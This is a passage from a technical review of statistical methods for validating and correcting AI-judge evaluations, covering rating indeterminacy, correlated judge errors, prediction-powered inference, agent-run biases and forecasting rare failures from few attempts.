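Judge A interprets the output exactly as people do, but when both options are acceptable, it picks "yes" 80% of the time and people pick it 20% of the time. Judge B always treats only one option as acceptable, but its forced choices match the human ones, so a standard validation would select it. If the policy is to block any output that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, judge A makes the same decision as the human raters, and judge B lets the output through. Collecting more forced choices wouldn't reveal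 the problem, because judge B and the human raters would still have the same O.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. When raters had to choose a single option, validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could mark every reasonable option. The typical loss was smaller. The comparison treats ratings that allow several options as the better standard, which is sensible for ambiguous questions but makes no difference when only one answer is defensible.

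Evaluators can avoid the problem by letting raters tick several options, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This also matters for calibration sets, because an evaluator who estimates a judge's error rates from forced human choices will count some of the judge's reasonable ratings as errors.

### Rubrics with more than two levels

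Vossler, Xia and colleagues, in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, treat the judge's quality as unknown and ask when an evaluator can rank AI models without trusted marks. They represent models and judges as points in a geometric figure called a simplex. For a pass/fail test, the simplex is a line from "all answers fail" to "all answers pass", and each model's position on it is its pass rate. An imperfect judge shortens the line but keeps the models in order, as long as it passes good answers more often than bad ones and has the same error rates for every model.

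With three levels, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner stands for a model whose answers are all at one level. An imperfect judge distorts the triangle, and the distortion can change which model has the higher average. Suppose a judge produces the marks in the first two rows of this table:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's marks | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
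| Model B, judge's marks | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Model B, true levels if the judge is harsh | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.10 |

If the judge is perfect, model A is better. But suppose the judge gives a 0 to half of the answers that deserve a 1 and marks all others correctly. Model A has no answers that deserve a 1, so its true average is still 1.00, while model B's is 1.10, which makes model B better. Both assumptions about the judge fit the marks exactly, so marking more answers wouldn't show which model is better.

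Vossler and colleagues see this as a formal basis for the common belief that AI judges work better with two scoring levels than with more. Their Bayesian method puts a prior on the judge's quality, then varies the prior to see whether the ranking changes. In experiments on benchmark data, rankings based entirely on AI judges were robust on many datasets but not all. Their intervals also had substantially higher coverage than those from existing methods. Adding a source of uncertainty should raise coverage, so the higher coverage supports including uncertainty about judge quality but doesn't show that any particular prior is right.

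The previous section's calculation, in which a pass mark discarded 37% of the information, assumed that the analyst knew how the judge used each level. An evaluator can learn this from a good calibration set and benefit from the extra levels, but without such a set the extra levels add more ways for the judge to be wrong.

### Panels of judges

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to take the majority vote or median of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors.

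Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often errors coincide. They gave Jev, the Decider and three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) the same 5,003 pairs of an output and a rubric criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human marks. From each of seven test sets with ordered levels, they took Jev's 12 most confident errors, 84 in total. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

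Judges that are all harsh would often repeat one another's errors anyway. The baseline allows for this by using how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other outputs with the same criterion and human mark. It predicted 50.3%. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against a predicted 47.9%. Confident errors are an extreme selection, but over all of Jev's errors the rate still exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven test sets. More reasoning effort and more expensive models from the same companies made little difference to Jev's result.

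Some of these errors may be reasonable answers. Seventy-two of Jev's 84 confident errors came from test sets with several human raters per item, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those 72. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the raters' average to a single level, so the judges may often have agreed on another defensible level. This can't explain the 10 errors on items where all the raters agreed.

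No median of the judges' marks was reliably more accurate than the best single judge. That comparison somewhat understates the value of panels, because an evaluator needs human marks to know which judge is best. Without those marks, using a panel reduces the risk of relying on the worst judge, and it can lessen the effect of biases that judges don't share, such as a preference for models from their own family.

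Shared errors also undermine the earlier calculation that nine judges cut a 3-point error to 1 point, because it assumed that each judge's leniency was independent of the others'. If half of the variance is common to all AI judges, nine judges reduce the error only to √(4.5 + 4.5/9), or 2.2 points, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 2.1.

Agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that either is right. On all seven ordered test sets, Jev and the three language models agreed more with one another than with people. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies marked by people, their average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human marks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

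In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents carried out simulated physics experiments, and GPT-5.2 graded 1,850 runs from 0 to 4. GPT-5.4 then regraded 207 of them as a check. It gave 163 runs, or 79%, the same score, raised 37 by one point and one by two, and lowered six by one. The average score rose by 0.16 points. If the differences were only random inconsistency, we'd expect about as many decreases as increases, so GPT-5.4 was very probably more lenient than GPT-5.2.

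The top two and bottom two agent configurations kept their places under the second judge, and none in the middle moved by more than one position. Cai and colleagues therefore treat their scores as uncertain by about 0.2 points and the middle of the ranking as unsettled. The 0.2-point figure is a lower limit on the judges' error, because both judges came from OpenAI and used the same AI-written analysis of the agent's code. Any mistake in that analysis would have affected both scores.

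### What a pass mark costs

A small average difference between judges can become a large difference in pass rates. ELLIPSE, one of the seven benchmarks in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, contains essays by people learning English. The Decider's marks averaged 0.46 levels below the human ones. The top two levels contained 36.3% of cases under the human marks but only 10.7% under the Decider's. If the pass mark were the second-highest level, the Decider's pass rate would be less than a third of the human rate. For Jev and the three language models, the share of cases in the top two levels was at most 4.2%.

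The human pass rate is also sensitive to rounding. For 46.8% of the ELLIPSE marks, the raters' average fell exactly halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up. When they rounded down instead, the Decider's average difference from the human marks almost disappeared. If evaluators reported the unrounded averages, later analysts could see how much the results depend on this choice.

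Pass marks also hide differences between kinds of failure. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers, 20% of near misses and 2% of hopeless ones. Two AI models each give good answers 20% of the time, but all of the first model's failures are hopeless and all of the second's are near misses. The judge then passes 19.6% of the first model's answers and 34% of the second's. An analyst who sees only pass or fail might assume one false positive rate for both models and conclude that the second is much more capable. With the original levels, the analyst could see why the rates differ. Correcting with a separate false positive rate for each model would also work, but requires calibration data for each.

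Still, a pass/fail label is more useful when only a complete answer matters. Suppose one model scores 2 out of 4 on every answer, while another scores 4 on half of its answers and 0 on the rest. Both average 2, but if an attack works only with complete instructions, the first model never enables it and the second does so half the time. The average gives credit for incomplete instructions, so a risk model should use the pass rate in this case. A yes/no question is also easier to calibrate, because human experts have to check the judge at only one boundary.

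The pass mark should then reflect what the decision requires. Guerdan and colleagues describe the cutoff for calling an item toxic as a policy choice, and in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, it is half of the raters. Using a judge's most likely label effectively sets a cutoff too, but without considering the consequences. Suppose letting a dangerous output through is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. Blocking is then the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, but a filter that uses the most likely of two labels blocks only above 50%. Even when the final decision is yes or no, the evaluator should keep the probability until the decision-maker has chosen the cutoff.

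### From labels to risk estimates

None of these experiments compared a capability trend or risk model based on the reduced labels with one based on the full marks. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on preference pairs and say that they didn't explore the effects on human decisions. Guerdan and colleagues went further, examining filtering decisions and estimates of how common toxic outputs are. Vossler and colleagues looked at rankings, as did Cai and colleagues.

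Accuracy on individual answers is a poor substitute for that comparison. Suppose 80 of 200 answers deserve a pass. One way of reducing the marks wrongly passes 10 answers and wrongly fails another 10, so the pass rate is still 40%. A second method wrongly passes 10 answers and makes no other errors, so it is more accurate on individual answers, but its pass rate is 45%. If the pass rate is the chance of success at each of five independent steps in an attack, the first method gives the correct probability for the whole attack, 1.0%, while the second gives 1.8%.

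To test the effect directly, researchers would have to keep the judge's full distributions, reduce them in several ways and run the same risk model on each version. They would then compare the results with an estimate based on trusted human marks for the same answers.

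## Experiments on correcting pass rates for judge error

An evaluator can seldom get trusted human marks for every answer. But the evaluator can have both the judge and a trusted grader mark a small calibration set to estimate how often the judge errs, then use the result to adjust the pass rate on a much larger set that only the judge has marked. Researchers have tested several such adjustments on data with a known true pass rate. As before, numbers without a named source are invented.

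### Inverting the misclassification formula

A judge's observed pass rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate. Solving this for the true rate gives

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In the first section's 50-task evaluation, the judge passed 40% of 200 answers. Suppose an expert and the judge both mark 100 further answers, each to a different task. The expert passes 30 of them. The judge passes 27 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, so its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 20%. The corrected rate is (40 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 28.6%.

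This estimate is uncertain because the observed rate and both error rates come from limited samples. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a standard approximation that combines all three:

variance of the corrected rate ≈ [V + r² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − r)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here r is the true rate, V is the squared standard error of the observed rate, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set. Having the judge mark more answers reduces only V.

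In the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 9.3 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 47% and includes the policy's 45% threshold. If the developer treated the judge's two estimated error rates as exact, that would be another plug-in analysis. The standard error would then be 7.6 points, and the interval would end at 43%, below the threshold.

Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the observed rate. With a gap of 0.7, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the corrected rate. With a gap of 0.1, it becomes a 10-point error, and any error in the gap itself makes this worse. The correction can also produce an impossible rate, such as −7% if this judge passed only 15% of another model's answers.

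The correction can therefore be less accurate than the raw rate. In the example, the raw rate is 11.4 points too high and has a standard error of 5.3 points, which together give a typical error of 12.6 points. The correction reduces that to 9.3 points. With only 20 calibration answers, however, the corrected rate's typical error would be about 14 points, so the raw rate would be more accurate. The correction also only adds noise when the true rate is 67%, because this judge's two kinds of mistake cancel at that rate. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes, Matthias Greiner warned epidemiologists in 2003 that the corrected estimate can have the larger mean squared error.

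In this example, the corrected estimate is less accurate than the raw one, but its interval contains the true rate, while the raw interval just misses it.

### Using the human marks directly

The correction uses the 100 calibration answers only to measure the judge's errors. But the expert passed 30% of those answers, and if they are a random sample of the answers that interest the developer, that 30% is itself an estimate of the true pass rate. Its standard error is 4.6 points, half that of the corrected rate, so the developer would have got a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

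Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust it:

PPI estimate = human rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on the main set − judge's rate on the calibration set)

With λ set to 1, the example gives 30 + (40 − 41), or 29%. The judge's leniency raises both of its rates, so it cancels out. The remaining difference reflects whether the calibration set happened to contain better or worse answers than the main set. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human marks.

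How much a judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the trusted ones. If the judge marks an unlimited number of answers and the calibration set is a random sample of them, the large-sample formulas in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* imply that PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human estimate by 1 − ρ². The same assumptions give a multiplier of (1 − ρ²)/ρ² for the inverted formula. This table applies both to a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones:

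| True rate | 1% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ² | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Human marks needed to match 100 used alone: inverted formula | 670 | 80 | 37 |
| Human marks needed to match 100 used alone: PPI++ | 87 | 44 | 27 |

The inverted formula gives a more precise estimate than human marks alone only if ρ² is above one half. When the behaviour is rare, even this fairly accurate judge makes the estimate much less precise, because most of its passes are mistakes and the evaluator has to subtract an uncertain number. PPI++ doesn't have this problem, but for rare behaviour it only slightly reduces the number of human marks needed.

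Choi and colleagues estimated such savings on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Eight AI models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and test-taker and 413,562 verdicts. In just 6 of the 56 pairs, the inverted formula needed fewer human marks than checking a random sample of answers. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, it never did. These are best-case figures, since they assume unlimited verdicts from the judge and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration set.

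A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human marks as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 89% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and would have saved nearly a third of the human marks. A judge that accepts almost every answer will look accurate when most answers are right, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

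Choi and colleagues calculate that, with the judge's own fees included, using the judge in the six favourable pairs would save money only if a human mark cost more than about $0.09 in the best pair and $21.55 in the worst. Experts who assess dangerous biology or cyber work probably cost more than that per answer, but they may also grade long, open-ended answers, for which the error rates could be very different.

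These results are about the inverted formula, so they understate how much a judge can help. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of right answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. With these rates and a test-taker that is right half the time, compared with direct checking, the inverted formula would need nearly four times as many human marks and PPI++ would need about a fifth fewer.

Evaluators can also make direct checking more efficient. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and drew 200 for checking, in proportion to each group's size. The typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Drawing the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two large groups. The stated confidence doesn't need to be accurate, because the evaluator uses it only to form the groups.

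### Certifying that failures are below a limit

A safety policy may require only a yes-or-no answer on whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test from Feng and colleagues, described in an earlier section, certifies a model if the judge's reported failure rate is far enough below a converted limit. In their main simulation, the limit was 25%, humans marked 100 outputs, the judge marked 10,000, and the test was allowed a 5% chance of certifying a model whose true failure rate was at the limit.

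Their formulas show how much the judge's quality matters. A model with a true failure rate of 15% ought to be certified, and a test that uses only the 100 human marks certifies it about 79% of the time. Adding a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs raises this to 94%. If the judge catches 70% and wrongly flags 20%, the chance falls to 30%, because the test must allow for so much uncertainty about the error rates.

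Feng and colleagues then ran the tests on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, and on SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying unsafe responses. They tested small models and used Llama models as judges. All the tests kept wrong certifications to about 5%. The test based on the judge's error rates beat human marks alone when the judge was good, but versions of PPI usually beat both, especially with poor judges. No practical method matched a test that knew the judge's exact error rates, so much of the value of a cheap judge is lost because those rates have to be estimated.

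The theorem allows the probability of a wrong certification to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows, which is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee the paper describes. Feng and colleagues also warn that their bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. With a 1% failure rate, 100 calibration outputs have a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would leave the evaluator with no estimate of the true positive rate. The experiments support the test for fairly common failures, but a safety policy about catastrophic behaviour would usually set a much lower limit on the failure rate.

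*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* tries to make better use of a small calibration set. It estimates the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make all the marks most probable. It also restricts each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the calibration set. This limit prevents implausible estimates when there are few human marks.

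On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, similar to the improvement from about 10% more human marks. A version that also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more marks. The gains were largest when human marks were scarce. Mean squared error measures the accuracy of the estimate, but a forecaster who receives the result also needs an interval with the right coverage.

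Assuming limits on the judge's error rates that exclude the real rates causes a bias that more data can't remove. The paper shows that, when errors in the assumed rates are small, a one-point error in the false positive rate matters (1 − r)/r times as much as a one-point error in the true positive rate, where r is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 99 times as much. An evaluator looking for rare failures should therefore devote much of the human effort to outputs that are probably safe, to learn how often the judge wrongly flags safe outputs.

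### Borrowing error rates from another model

PPI needs human marks for the model under evaluation, but the inverted formula needs only the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests the effect of measuring those rates once and reusing them for every new model.

Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

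| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Inverted formula, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's raw pass rates ranked the wrong model first, and correcting them with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers more than doubled the error. The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also passed 60.5% of Qwen's wrong answers. Applying these Qwen rates to Gemma's overall pass rate of 69.9% gives a corrected accuracy of (69.9 − 60.5)/(98.8 − 60.5), or about 25%. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

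Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Only PPI++ put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. A second judge produced a very similar overestimate with the same calibration questions, so the miss may be due to an unlucky sample of those questions.

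The paper recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. This would have clearly shown the problem in biology, where the gap was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. It would not have done so in mathematics, where the gaps were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for their difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. A calibration set can easily be too small to detect a difference in error rates large enough to reverse a close comparison.

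In the same paper's simulations, the borrowed correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected comparison when the judge's TPR − FPR differed most between the two models (0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other). The true difference between the models was 5 points.

Comparisons of raw pass rates can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as judge, passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, while the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. It overstated both by about 39 points, so its estimate of the difference, 2.5 points, was close to the true 2.6. A forecaster could have used the raw pass rates to rank the two models, but entering either rate in a risk model would have meant using a success rate more than twice the true one.

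### Errors that depend on what the model did

A judge's errors can differ between models even if it isn't told which model it is grading. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) study agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing runs marked by experts. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. The paper doesn't rerun that analysis, and longer runs may be harder to judge for reasons other than length. Still, a judge with this pattern of errors would penalise any agent whose successful runs tend to be long.

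If an evaluator corrects agent a's score with error rates from a calibration set, marked here with a zero, the remaining bias in a large sample is

bias = [r × (TPRₐ − TPR₀) + (1 − r) × (FPRₐ − FPR₀)] / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

where r is the agent's true success rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of quick successes and 40% of slow ones, and always passes 5% of failures. The calibration set contains equal numbers of quick and slow successes, so its TPR is 65%. Agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks and 80% of its successes are quick. Agent B succeeds on 55% and 80% of its successes are slow. The corrected rates are 62.5% for A and 41% for B, which reverses the true order. Collecting a larger calibration set of the same kind wouldn't help.

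Ameur and colleagues tested this on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates for the calibration runs, so any remaining bias came from applying those rates to other agents. The bias reached 24.5 percentage points, and the intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time on average. In 250 repetitions, the correction never ranked all four agents correctly. Because they designed the simulation to make the judge's errors vary between runs, these figures show how badly the correction can fail but not how often it does.

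An evaluator could estimate separate error rates for each kind of run, but that takes a lot of data. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task type and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration marks, only 21% of the agents' runs fell in groups with at least five marked successes and five marked failures, and the corrected rate was off by an average of 18.8 points. With 4,800 marks, the average error was still 7.7 points.

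Checking a random sample of each agent's own runs worked much better. The evaluator first predicts every run's result from its features and the judge's verdict. Each run then has a known probability, say 12%, of being checked by human experts. For each checked run, the evaluator subtracts the prediction from the human mark and divides the result by 0.12, so that the checked run also represents similar unchecked runs. Adding these scaled differences to the predictions and averaging over all runs gives an unbiased estimate even if the predictions are poor. Like PPI, the method uses the judge to reduce variance and human marks to remove bias.

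In the 48-group test, this reduced the average error to about 2 points. In the four-agent test, the bias was below 0.3 points and average coverage was 94% to 95%. The comparison is uneven because the random check needs human marks for every new agent and borrowed error rates don't. But Ameur and colleagues make a good case that an evaluator with any budget for human marks should spend it on a random sample of the runs being evaluated.

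Without such a sample, an evaluator can report a range. In another of their examples, 20% of an agent's runs were of a kind the calibration data didn't cover. Allowing any success rate on those runs put the overall rate between 44.5% and 64.5%, a range that included the true rate of 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is outside that range.

The evaluator should also decide in advance when to stop checking. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs, it contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of simulations. A wider interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%. An evaluator who keeps collecting human marks until a model is clearly below a threshold needs the wider interval.

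### Measuring variation without a calibration set

Without human marks, an evaluator can still measure how much the result depends on the set-up. For the AILuminate safety test, Messing ran every combination of 141 responses, five wordings of the judge's prompt, three temperatures and three judges eight times, which produced 50,760 verdicts for about $12. He then modelled each verdict as the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the response, wording, temperature and judge, an effect for each pair of these, and a random remainder. The estimated variance of each effect shows how much it contributes to the variation in verdicts.

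For a single verdict, the largest contribution, 43.9%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Overall leniency matters more for the average score, as described in the first section. Neither leniency nor the effect of wording averages out over more responses, so in Messing's simulation the usual interval contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

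These shares depend on the judges and on the statistical model. In a follow-up, the share for disagreement about particular responses was 23.8% with the original mix of stronger and weaker judges and 60.6% with three of the strongest commercial models. In the main data, where 94% of verdicts were "safe", switching to a logit scale raised the share from 44% to 87%. An evaluator should therefore run a small pilot rather than copy percentages from another benchmark.

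The fitted model also predicts which extra spending would help most. For AILuminate, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and reduce it by only another 3%. Messing tested this kind of planning against known answers on MMLU, another multiple-choice test. For the same budget, the planned design had about half the error of the usual one. Its intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the usual intervals.

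A calibration set can remove a bias that judges share, which averaging over the judges can't do. In the mathematics test from the previous comparison, Mistral Large passed 77.6% of Gemma's answers and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, passed 71.0%. The corresponding PPI++ estimates were 74.2% and 74.1%, and the true accuracy was 73.8%. The two estimates agree partly because they use the same human marks, but the choice of judge made almost no difference after correction. An evaluator with a good calibration set for the model being tested can therefore leave out most of the extra allowance for judge choice that the mathematics required.

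### Mistakes in the human marks

All these corrections treat the human marks as correct. If the calibration set is a random sample of the model's outputs, a perfect correction recovers the pass rate that human graders would have given. When the behaviour is rare, that can be far from the true rate. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are dangerous, and human graders flag 95% of the dangerous outputs and 2% of the safe ones. As the graders and the judge mark more outputs, the corrected rate of dangerous outputs will approach 2.9%.

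Most of the experiments can't show the effect of errors in the human marks. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so the simulated human checkers in Choi and colleagues' study never make a mistake, and the paper lists noise in human marks as something it doesn't fully model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the human marks carries over to their certificates.

In one of Messing's datasets, nine raters judged which of two countries each of 50 AI responses favoured. Their agreement was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their combined judgement had a much higher reliability of 0.85. AI judges matched the raters' majority vote 66% to 84% of the time, depending on the judge, wording and temperature. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80%, which beat 73% of the individual set-ups. If the evaluator had calibrated against a single rater, some of the AI judges'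 apparent errors would have been that rater's own.

Having several experts mark each calibration output reduces the problem if they make different mistakes. In the example with rare dangerous outputs, using the majority vote of three experts with independent errors would lower the corrected rate from 2.9% to about 1.1%. If all three flag the same safe outputs because the rubric is ambiguous, the rate stays at about 2.9%, and the evaluator has to fix the rubric.

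## Forecasts of rare failures from few attempts

Even with a perfect judge, a pass rate from a few attempts is a poor guide to rare events. An evaluator who sees no failures reports a failure rate of 0%, and a forecaster who treats that number as exact will predict no failures however many people use the AI model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Numbers without a named source are again invented.

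### No failures in 20 attempts

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task without failing, and its developer wants to know the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 attempts. If the failure rate is p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. In the plug-in analysis, p is the observed rate, 0/20, so the chance comes out as 0%. But a model that fails 3% of the time would complete 20 attempts without failing 54% of the time, and would fail at least once in the next 100 attempts 95% of the time.

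A Bayesian analysis averages over possible failure rates, weighting each by its probability given no failures in 20 attempts. With a uniform prior, the chance of no failure in the next 100 attempts is 21/121, so the chance of at least one is about 83%. With another reasonable prior, Beta(0.1, 1), which puts half its probability on failure rates below 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 16%.

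| Result so far | Plug-in | Uniform prior | Beta(0.1, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 attempts | 0% | 83% | 16% |
| 1 failure in 20 attempts | 99% | 97% | 86% |
| 0 failures in 2,000 attempts | 0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

Both Bayesian answers account for the uncertainty correctly, yet they differ by a factor of five. Twenty attempts are too few to show which prior is better, so accounting for the uncertainty shows how little the developer knows but doesn't add to that knowledge. Unless results from similar models and tasks favour one prior, the evaluator should again report the answer under several priors. Observing even one failure brings the two answers much closer together.

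Replacing the zero with a small positive rate doesn't solve the problem. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean failure rate is 1/22, or 4.5%. Using that rate gives a forecast of 99% instead of 83%, because of the curvature described earlier.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a language model that reproduced a passage almost word for word in about 1.1% of 10,000 samples, while a budget of about 20 samples produced no reproductions. At the 1.1% rate, the chance of at least one reproduction in 100 samples is about two thirds.

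The paper also notes that estimating a small probability reliably takes orders of magnitude more attempts than seeing the event once. If the true rate is 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one failure, but an estimate with a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about 9,900. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging intervals relative to the size of the rate, and the same applies to standard errors. A standard error of 0.1 percentage points is a tenth of a 1% rate but ten times a 0.01% rate.

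### Repeated attempts at many tasks

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts "pass@k". In safety work the "success" is often something the developer wants to prevent. For one task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The average of pass@k over a set of tasks depends on how p varies between them as well as on its average. In both sets below, the average success rate is 1%. The evaluator makes 20 attempts at each task and forecasts average pass@100:

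| Set of tasks | True pass@100 | Forecast from each task's observed rate | Forecast from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a rate of 1% | 63% | 18% | 63% |
| One task in ten has a rate of 10%, the rest 0% | 10% | 9% | 63% |

Using each task's observed success rate fails badly on the first set because about 82% of the tasks have no successes in 20 attempts, so their forecast chance of success is zero. Using the overall success rate fails on the second set because it spreads the successes over tasks that really are impossible.

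An evaluator with at least k attempts per task can avoid both errors by calculating what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains a success. With fewer attempts, the evaluator needs a model of how the rates vary. The beta-binomial model, which appeared earlier as a form of partial pooling, assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution with two unknown parameters, α and β. The probability of s successes in n attempts at a task is then

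C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts from n and B is a standard function called the beta function. The analyst chooses the α and β that make the counts for all the tasks most probable, then calculates

average pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

This model estimates a rate above zero even for a task with no successes. With 100 tasks, both sets above would produce about 20 successes in 2,000 attempts, but these would be spread over about 18 tasks in the first set and about 9 in the second. The beta-binomial uses this difference to estimate how much success rates vary between tasks. The other tasks in effect provide the prior that was missing when there was only one task.

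*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applied a beta-binomial adjustment to success rates predicted from the text of mathematics questions. The adjustment brought the forecasts closer to the observed average pass@k, though only for up to ten attempts.

After a large number of attempts k, nearly all the tasks without a success have success rates below about 1/k, so the forecast depends on the lowest rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average chance of no success in k attempts falls in proportion to k^−b for large k. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, b equals its parameter α. With an α of 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halves the share of tasks without a success, even though the chance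 of no success on any single task falls exponentially.

A small sample is least informative when the success rate is low. A hundred attempts will usually produce no successes whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, but the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts differs greatly between the two rates.

### Forecasts checked against larger samples

Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the exponent b. The usual method calculates average pass@k for several small values of k and fits a straight line on logarithmic scales. Their method estimates each task's success rate, sorts the rates into bins and fits a distribution to the bins. The lowest bin is for rates too small to measure.

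The two methods gave similar exponents when fitted to all the data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 safety prompts. To measure their error, Schaeffer and colleagues generated synthetic data with a known exponent and used only part of it. The distribution-based method had about a tenth of the straight-line method's relative error. This result supports modelling how rates vary between tasks, but it doesn't test the loss from reducing counts to rates, because neither method models the raw counts.

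Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared such a two-stage fit with a beta-binomial model of the raw counts. They used recorded attempts at coding, mathematics and safety tasks, and treated the results of 10,000 attempts per task as the truth. They forecast average pass@k for k up to 1,000, using roughly 1 to 100 attempts per task. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the truth across the models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The two-stage fit consistently forecast too few successes at large k, while the straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%.

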